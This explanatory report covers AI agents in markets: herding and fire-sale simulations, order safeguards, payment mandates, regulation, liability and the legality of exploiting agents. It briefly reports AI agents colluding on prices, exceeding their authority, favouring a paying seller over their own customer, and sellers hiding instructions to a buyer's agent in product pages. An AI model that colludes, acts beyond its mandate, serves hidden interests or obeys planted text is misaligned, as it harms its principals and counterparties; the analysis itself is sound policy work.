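In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) compared types of trading program using two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. They trained each type by reinforcement learning with a different reward. Herd followers received a bonus for holding more of a coin when its price had been rising. "Manipulators" received a bonus for trading often and gave most weight to near-term rewards. Rational traders received a penalty for volatility and frequent trading.

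The herd followers had the most frequent periods of stress, but these were short, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest. These results do not by themselves show that manipulation is a more serious threat to a market than herding.

The experiment cannot support that conclusion. Each program traded alone against recorded prices that its orders could not move, so the manipulators could not manipulate other traders. Two of the rational traders had stopped trading. "Stress" meant hours in which a program's own strategy lost more than 2%, not trouble in the market. The researchers judged a single training run per set-up by looking at charts, and they present the results as a reason for further tests.

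A theoretical follow-up by the lead author reverses the reassuring half of the contrast. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models a market where a formula sets the price and trades do move it. In each period the price change is the sum of random news and a push from traders who react to the last change. Suppose herd followers push in the same direction as the last move, with a force equal to one standard deviation of the news. After a fall, the price then falls again 84% of the time, so a run of falls lasts on average

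$$\frac{1}{1-0.84}\approx 6.3\ \text{periods}$$

If traders with the same amount of money trade against the last move instead, another fall follows only 16% of the time, and the average run lasts 1.2 periods. The two markets have identical volatility and trading volume, so an observer couldn't use either measure to tell which market is dangerous.

In this model, a herd follower sells half of a full position after each fall, so it holds nothing after two falls and its own losses are still brief. But its selling helps prolong the decline for everybody else.

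Traders who care only about profit do not correct this herding. Betting against the herd loses money because the herd keeps pushing the price the same way, while joining it becomes more profitable as more traders join. In one simulation of traders that learn, almost all of them abandoned trend following when 15% started out doing it, but almost all adopted it when 40% did. When nearly all of them followed the trend, the average run of falling prices grew from 2.6 periods to 3.6.

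Market makers can steady this market because they earn a spread for taking the other side of trades. But when traders put too much money into following trends, the market makers all leave at once, as many firms did in the 2010 flash crash. They return only after the amount of trend-following money has fallen well below the level that drove them out.

Much of this depends on the assumption that traders have no outside price to compare with. If the same coin trades elsewhere at a lower price, selling into the herd can be profitable. The real data also show no sign of such strong herding. Hourly falls of more than 2% came in runs that averaged about 1.1 hours, only slightly longer than chance would produce, and Aldridge attributes the difference to volatile hours coming in clusters.

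### Selling at the same time

Crowding can occur without speculators. In October 1987, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated what might happen if AI agents managed many ordinary people's savings with similar rules.

Each client's agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The risk check runs every day. Some agents sell when markets become volatile, and others halve their holdings after a large loss. Either rule is a reasonable way to protect one client.

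Kohli first describes the resulting spiral with a formula. An initial fall makes the agents sell, which lowers the price further and makes them sell again:

$$\text{total fall}=\frac{\text{initial fall}}{1-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\pi\,\varepsilon\,\lambda\,\alpha}{D}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the market that agents manage, $\pi$ is the fraction of that share under an automatic selling rule, and $\varepsilon$ is how much the rule sells for a given fall in price. The ratio $\lambda/D$ measures how much sales move the price, and it is larger when the market can absorb less selling.

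Suppose a client has 60% of her money in shares, and her agent's rule cuts that holding by three times whatever she loses. A 1% fall in share prices costs her 0.6% of her wealth, so the holding must shrink by 1.8% of her wealth. The fall has already removed 0.6%, and the agent sells the other 1.2%, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.2. Suppose also that half of the agents' money follows this rule, and that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5% (all these numbers are invented).

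| Agents' share of the market | κ | Multiplier | A 4% fall becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.7% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 10 | 40% |

The multiplier grows without bound as $\kappa$ approaches 1. Kohli's full simulation shows much less amplification because it assumes that the price effect grows with the square root of the amount sold, so each further round of selling matters less. Even in a harsher version, where price effects grew in proportion to sales and every agent used selling rules, the estimated $\kappa$ reached only 0.06, a multiplier of about 1.06. Most of the damage in the simulation therefore probably comes from many agents making their first sale together rather than from a long spiral of further selling.

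The main settings come from a mixture of measurement and assumption.

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of the market | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | Scenario |
| Clients using the largest AI provider | 80.5% | Worldwide chatbot use, September 2026 |
| Agents that sell when volatility rises | 50% | Modeled on existing volatility-managed portfolios |
| Agents that halve their holdings after a 15% loss | 30% | Modeled on portfolio insurance |
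| Time taken to complete a trade | One day | Assumption about agents |
| Past share returns | 1990 to 2022 | Real data for 20 US companies |

With these settings, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, no matter how many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that number to only 3.5, because different models tend to agree.

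Kohli measures extreme losses by looking at how far the agents alone push down the market index over five days, and taking the fall that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% when they managed 15%. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall deepened from about 40% to about 48%. The slower decline of 2008 ended no deeper, because the agents sold early and had started buying again before prices reached bottom.

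### Why changing the rules helped and changing the models did not

Kohli then applied several remedies to all the agents at once, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on extreme index losses |
|---|---|
| Ten AI providers of equal size | 0% (±5) |
| Views tailored more to each client | +6% (±3) |
| Large random variations added to views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
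| A limit on agents' total daily trading once it becomes heavy | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk thresholds for different agents | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The three measures that diversified the agents' views did not help. An agent that likes one share usually buys it by selling another, so shared opinions crowd clients into the same companies but don't make them leave the market. The automatic rules make clients leave at the same time. The combined changes to these rules had no measurable cost for clients.

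The best remedy depended on the agents' selling rule. For agents that sell when volatility rises, varying the thresholds cut extreme losses by 65%, while slower trading cut them by 19%. For agents that sell after losses, slower trading cut extreme losses by 34%, and varying the thresholds made no clear difference.

The finding about views depends on simulated agents that follow fixed rules and mostly make small changes to their portfolios. A real language model might tell millions of clients to sell everything after the same alarming headline. Kohli's own test of false information supports this concern. The index fell by about 1.05% when the views of the provider serving 80% of clients became wrongly pessimistic for five days, but by only 0.19% when the same happened to one of ten equal providers. Having several providers therefore still helps protect against one of them going wrong.

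Agents can also react alike without sharing a provider or a written rule. The European Central Bank describes simulated Q-learning investors that withdraw from a fund too readily. Withdrawing brings a small but certain return, while staying can bring nothing if the fund's assets default. Each default during training lowers the value an investor assigns to staying, so investors that learn separately can all learn to withdraw too readily.

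Kohli's model also leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell just ahead of them. Because all the agents adopted each remedy at the same time, the results do not show whether one client would gain by adopting it alone. A client whose agent spreads a sale over five days while everyone else sells on the first may get a worse price.

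## Safeguards for people and firms that delegate trading

Kohli tested remedies for crowding by applying them to every agent at once, but a single principal can prevent some other losses with ordinary code that checks each order before it leaves the agent. An instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute for such a check. In Liu and colleagues' haggling experiments, the untrained buyer was given its budget and still offered more than that in a tenth of its bargains.

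### Enforced limit prices and budgets

A limit price enforced in code stops an agent from trading at a loss. The code adds any fees to the agent's offer and discards the offer if the total exceeds the limit. A budget enforced the same way caps the agent's total spending in a day or a month, since a hundred unwanted purchases could each pass the price check.

Suppose each kilo of beans is worth $10 to the café owner and costs the wholesaler $6. On an order of 100 kilos, they have $400 to divide.

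| Price the agent accepts | Allowed by a $10 limit? | Owner's gain if the order goes through | Wholesaler's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.80 | No | −$80 | $480 |
| $9.80 | Yes | $20 | $380 |
| $8.00 | Yes | $200 | $200 |

The limit saves the owner from losing $80 in the first case. It has no effect in the second, where the wholesaler keeps 95% of the gains. The software in Liu and colleagues' study gave sellers this kind of protection by blocking any offer below their cost, but the trained buyer still took 84% of the surplus in completed deals.

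The owner can get a better split by setting the limit below what the beans are worth to her. If another supplier sells equally good beans for $8.50, a limit of $8.50 costs her nothing. If she has no alternative, a lower limit will sometimes leave her without beans. Suppose the wholesaler's cost is equally likely to be anything from $6 to $10 in a given week, and its program has learned to charge exactly her limit $L$ whenever that covers the cost. Her average gain per kilo is then

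$$(10-L)\times\frac{L-6}{4}$$

| Limit | Weeks with a purchase | Average weekly gain on 100 kilos |
|---|---|---|
| $9.80 | 95% | $19 |
| $9.00 | 75% | $75 |
| $8.00 | 50% | $100 |
| $7.00 | 25% | $75 |

In this worst case she does best with a limit of $8, although she misses half of her purchases. A higher limit would be better against a wholesaler that sometimes charged less than the limit.

All this assumes that the wholesaler has found out her limit, which an agent can reveal. The GPT-5.4 traders in Struski and colleagues' auctions often opened at exactly their limit price. The owner could keep the true limit in the code and give the model a more ambitious target, since a model can't reveal a number it was never given. She should also leave deadlines out of the prompt unless they are real.

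The code checks formal offers, but the agent may also make promises in its messages. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a discount after his trip. Under agency law, a principal may have to honor a promise if her own conduct gave the other side good reason to think the agent had authority to make it, even if she had privately limited that authority. A firm should tell counterparties that only a formal order commits it.

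### Approvals and caps on trading frequency

An approval threshold holds any order above a set amount until the principal confirms it. This would probably have stopped the agent in Project Deal from buying its owner a snowboard he already had.

Having to approve an agent's actions takes up the attention that people hoped to save by delegating. Fradkin and Horton describe users of agents as accepting somewhat worse decisions in return for less effort. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person to check every action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

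An owner can roughly calculate the price above which to check her agent's purchases. Suppose one purchase in 50 is a mistake that wastes a quarter of the price, and she catches every mistake when she checks. Checking then saves an average of 0.5% of the price. If a check takes a dollar's worth of her time, it is worthwhile for purchases above $200. If she catches only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to $400.

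A threshold for single orders misses losses that build up slowly, as Timber Hill's did. The threshold should also apply to the total spent with each counterparty. Because prices can move while an order waits for approval, the owner should approve a maximum price with an expiry time.

A cap on the number of trades mainly reduces fees. At DX Terminal Pro's rates, an agent that bought and sold with its whole balance 15 times would lose half its money to fees. A cap of three times would limit that loss to 13%. A cap could also help an agent that concedes a little each time it acts, as the fast robots did in Peng and colleagues' markets.

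Evidence from live prices gives some support for capping how often an agent trades, since the only trend-following DXAP agents that suffered liquidations were those with the frequency slider at its maximum. A cap should exempt orders that close a position, or it could trap the principal in a losing position. Trading less often can also make an agent easier to predict, as it might for Bichler and colleagues' distribution agent.

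### Letting a solver choose the price

Sobotka and colleagues found that models often had better information about an opponent than they used in their choices. One safeguard is to have the language model read messages, invoices and market news, then pass its estimates to a solver, a program that calculates the most profitable price.

Suppose the café owner also sells bags of roasted beans that cost her $4 each, and she would sell $120-10p$ bags a week at price $p$. Her profit is

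$$(p-4)(120-10p)$$

The best price is $8, which earns $160 a week. A solver finds this immediately, while an agent that experiments may take months. But if the solver's model overestimates demand as $160-10p$, the solver will charge $10 and earn only $120 a week. Its arithmetic is correct, but it can't detect the error in the estimate.

The evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect. The gains that Sobotka and colleagues calculated depended on reading the models' internal activations, which a business usually can't do with a leading model. The best-response firms in Deshpande and Jacobson's markets show that a simple solver can do well when it knows demand. A solver could also help a firm that wants to avoid collusion, because it can calculate the competitive price. The GPT-5-mini agents that Keppo and colleagues told not to collude priced barely above cost.

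A solver that considers only the current period gives up the gains from patient pricing, and a rival who works out its formula can predict it exactly. It also needs a market simple enough to express as a formula, which is harder when a wholesaler offers a lower price in exchange for a longer contract and later payment.

### Testing against an opponent trained to win

An agent that does well against a copy of itself may still be easy to exploit, as Tran and Yu's forced price cuts showed. A better test uses an opponent trained to earn as much as possible from the agent. The tester trains this opponent in a copy of the market, then runs both on new products or under new market conditions. She compares the agent's earnings in this test with its earnings against a sensible opponent that was not trained against it.

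Liu and colleagues' results illustrate what such a test can find. If the café owner's agent did as much worse against a trained opponent as the seller in their study, her gain on the $400 order would fall from $224 to $64. A limit price or approval threshold might not have revealed the loss, since every deal was profitable.

A small business could start with cheaper tests, such as running its agent against a scripted seller that won't yield, like the one Liu and colleagues used. A shop can also test its pricing agent in a simulation by forcing the rival to cut its price.

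Training an opponent costs more, because the agent has to answer thousands of times. Training against a fast imitation of the agent would be cheaper, but the imitation may lack the weakness that a real opponent would exploit. A good result applies only to the opponents that the tester tried, and she has to repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes. She should keep the trained opponent private, since anyone who obtained it could use it against her.

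### What brokers and exchanges must check

Under the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, brokers that send orders to an exchange must block those that exceed a customer's credit or capital limit, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must control these checks themselves and review them at least once a year. The SEC penalized Knight Capital under this rule.

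The rule treats an order sent by a customer's language model agent the same as one she typed herself. It therefore covers a retail customer's agent indirectly, through her broker or whichever firm sends the order to the exchange. It does not cover orders that a trading firm fills itself without using an exchange or a similar trading system. Even where it applies, it is aimed at runaway orders, so an agent could still lose most of a $5,000 account through hundreds of trades that each pass every check.

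European law has more detailed rules for algorithmic trading, which it defines as trading where a program decides details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. Trading by a language model agent fits this definition. Investment firms that trade this way must test their programs outside the live market, limit order prices and sizes, and monitor trading in real time. They also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders.

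These duties fall on investment firms, so an ordinary customer who trades her own money through a broker does not have to test her agent or give it a kill switch. If the broker supplies and runs the agent, the duties probably apply to the broker. Exchanges must have their own order limits, which cover her orders too.

The required tests also differ in purpose from the adversarial test described above. They check that a program behaves as intended and does not contribute to disorderly trading, so a program could pass them and still lose most of its gains to a rival. A kill switch also gives incomplete protection, because it cancels orders but does not sell what the agent has already bought. Even if the switch worked perfectly, an agent with a leveraged bitcoin position would still hold it.

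Price bands and trading halts protect everyone who trades a listed share, including people who delegate to an agent. For most large US companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can sell below $95. If the market for the share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Separate rules stop the whole US stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, except late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

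| Rule | Who must comply | Effect on a retail customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Firms that send orders to exchanges | Blocks some faulty or excessive orders |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms and exchanges | No direct duty on the customer |
| US price bands and halts | Exchanges and other places where shares trade | Apply to all its trades in listed shares |

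The bands would have prevented the one-cent sales of the 2010 flash crash, but a share can still reopen lower after a pause. Halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds on US markets made it harder to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in.

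These rules cover listed shares. They did not protect the agents that traded crypto contracts in the first Alpha Arena contest.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

When an agent buys goods, the seller and the bank need to know whether the customer authorized the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for this. A café owner could sign a mandate that lets her agent buy up to 100 kilos of a certain coffee, for at most $9 a kilo, before Friday. If she is present at the checkout, she can instead sign the exact basket and price.

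The signature is a number that software calculates from the text of the mandate and a secret key. If anyone changes the $9 to $10, the signature no longer matches. A payment company can refuse a purchase outside the mandate and can later show what the owner agreed to. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched a related system the same month. It gives the agent a payment token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time.

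Like a limit price, a mandate doesn't stop the agent from overpaying within the limit, so it may pay $9 for coffee it could have bought for $7. A seller that can read the mandate also learns the owner's limit, so a platform should show the maximum only to the payment company. Precise mandates take time to write, but a loose one such as "good coffee at a fair price" gives a computer little to check.

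No known study has measured how much mandates reduce losses. Mandates should help most with overspending and with disputes about what a customer authorized. They don't help if the agent misunderstands what the customer likes, which was the main weakness in Anthropic's markets for belongings and books.

### Who bears the loss

If an agent makes a poor purchase within its mandate, the principal normally bears the loss, because she authorized the deal and the seller delivered what it promised. As the economics blog Knowledge Problem points out, principals still face the financial and legal consequences when an agent behaves badly.

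Liability for purchases outside the mandate is less clear. US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50. The rules for debit payments offer similar protection if she reports the problem quickly, but they exclude payments by anyone she gave access to her account. These rules were written for people who misuse a card or a password, and how they apply to software that exceeds its instructions is uncertain. A signed mandate would at least establish what those instructions were.

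The owner might try to recover her loss from the company that made the agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that under US law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took care, while a service provider is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Product claims are unlikely to help her, because US courts generally do not allow them for purely financial losses. Her contract with the company will then matter most, and such contracts often limit what customers can recover.

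A firm can also owe money to people its agent harms. The same paper describes claims for negligent hiring, where a firm deployed an agent without finding out how it works, and negligent supervision, where it failed to monitor one. Logs, spending limits and test results would help a firm defend itself, but they could hurt its case if they showed it knew of a fault and did nothing.

Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty, but limits and mandates cannot enforce it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. A shopping platform that earns commissions from sellers might supply an agent that favors those who pay the most. Every purchase could be within the customer's budget, and she would have trouble noticing that the agent had served someone else's interests.

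### The Bank of England's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in his speech *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify market volatility and threaten market liquidity. Jakubowski (2026) reported the warning in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

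He had already raised collusion and volatility in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. In it, he also called for rigorous testing and said that firms' heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but he named herding as a potential risk, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

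Experiments support parts of Hall's warning. Language models often keep prices high together, and simulated agents can deepen a crash by selling at the same time. But those simulations rest on assumed selling rules and market shares, and language model agents have not caused any documented market crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks after the speech, describes the UK financial system as resilient but notes that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

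The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out whether agents herd. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that they are also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could restrict trading across a whole market if AI models failed. By September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch, according to the headline of Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026).

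A switch that stopped only AI agents would have to identify their orders, but an order from a retail customer's agent can look exactly like one the customer placed directly. Stopping all the agents at once could also remove buyers when the market most needs them, as happened in 2010 when trading firms separately paused trading.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. He recommends a more drastic safeguard, dividing markets so that people still have somewhere to trade if the AI-run part fails.

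Separating the markets would prevent some worthwhile trades. In the earlier example with four traders, Ana and Carl could produce a surplus of 7. If Ana and Dora used agents and had to trade in one market, and Ben and Carl traded in another, each pair would produce 3, for a total of 6. Brunnermeier's premise also doesn't always hold, since Larsen and Veiby understood Timber Hill's program well enough to beat it.

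Most official guidance applies existing duties to agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may exceed their authority or act without a person checking their work. It suggested that firms track what agents do and restrict what they can access. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that consumer law covers the actions of their AI agents much as it covers those of their employees. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, cautioned retail investors in 2025 against relying on AI tools alone for investment decisions. Little of this guidance addresses a customer whose own agent keeps accepting bad prices.

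### Whether exploiting an agent should be illegal

US and European law have no general rule against learning an opponent's habits. The wholesaler whose program discovers that a high opening quote earns more is bargaining normally. A trader breaks the law more easily by creating a false impression that leads others to trade. EU law prohibits trades and orders that give misleading signals or set an artificial price, unless they are made for legitimate reasons and follow accepted market practices. US law bans spoofing and prohibits moving a share's price through a series of trades to induce others to buy or sell.

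Some cases are less clear. All five judges who heard Larsen and Veiby's case in Norway's Supreme Court thought the trades met the definition of manipulation, but the majority acquitted them. US prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud for taking about $25 million from crypto trading bots in 2023, allegedly by luring the bots with bait transactions. Their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict.

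Contract law gives the loser only limited help. In 2017 a fault on the crypto platform Quoine left very few quotes in its market, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at its fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the usual rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program, and he had not foreseen this situation. A firm that trained its program against a known fault might be in a weaker position. But the law on mistake would rarely help the café owner, because her agent is not mistaken about the price when it agrees to pay $9.80.

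Supporters of a ban could use the Norwegian dissent's argument that an agent, unlike a person, may keep losing to the same trick for months. Hard bargaining can also destroy value because more deals collapse. People with cheaper agents may stop delegating if they keep losing to firms with better ones, even where an agent would save them time.

A broad ban would be very hard to enforce. The wholesaler's program needs no information about language models, so a court would have to separate illegal learning from ordinary trial and error. A ban could also hurt customers. Coin betting profited by undercutting a language model that kept returning to high prices, and a law against this would have protected those high prices. Firms would also have less reason to fix weak agents if they could sue whoever found the weakness.

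It makes more sense to prohibit only fake orders, trades made solely to create a false price, and text that secretly instructs another party's agent. The "reference price" line that most of Tran and Yu's trained agents copied suggests how effective such text might be. Existing laws on manipulation and fraud cover some of this conduct, but they are less clear about a seller who hides an instruction to an agent in an otherwise truthful product page. A seller could still open with a high price or refuse to lower it, and the café owner would have to protect herself by setting a better limit, using a better agent or finding another supplier.
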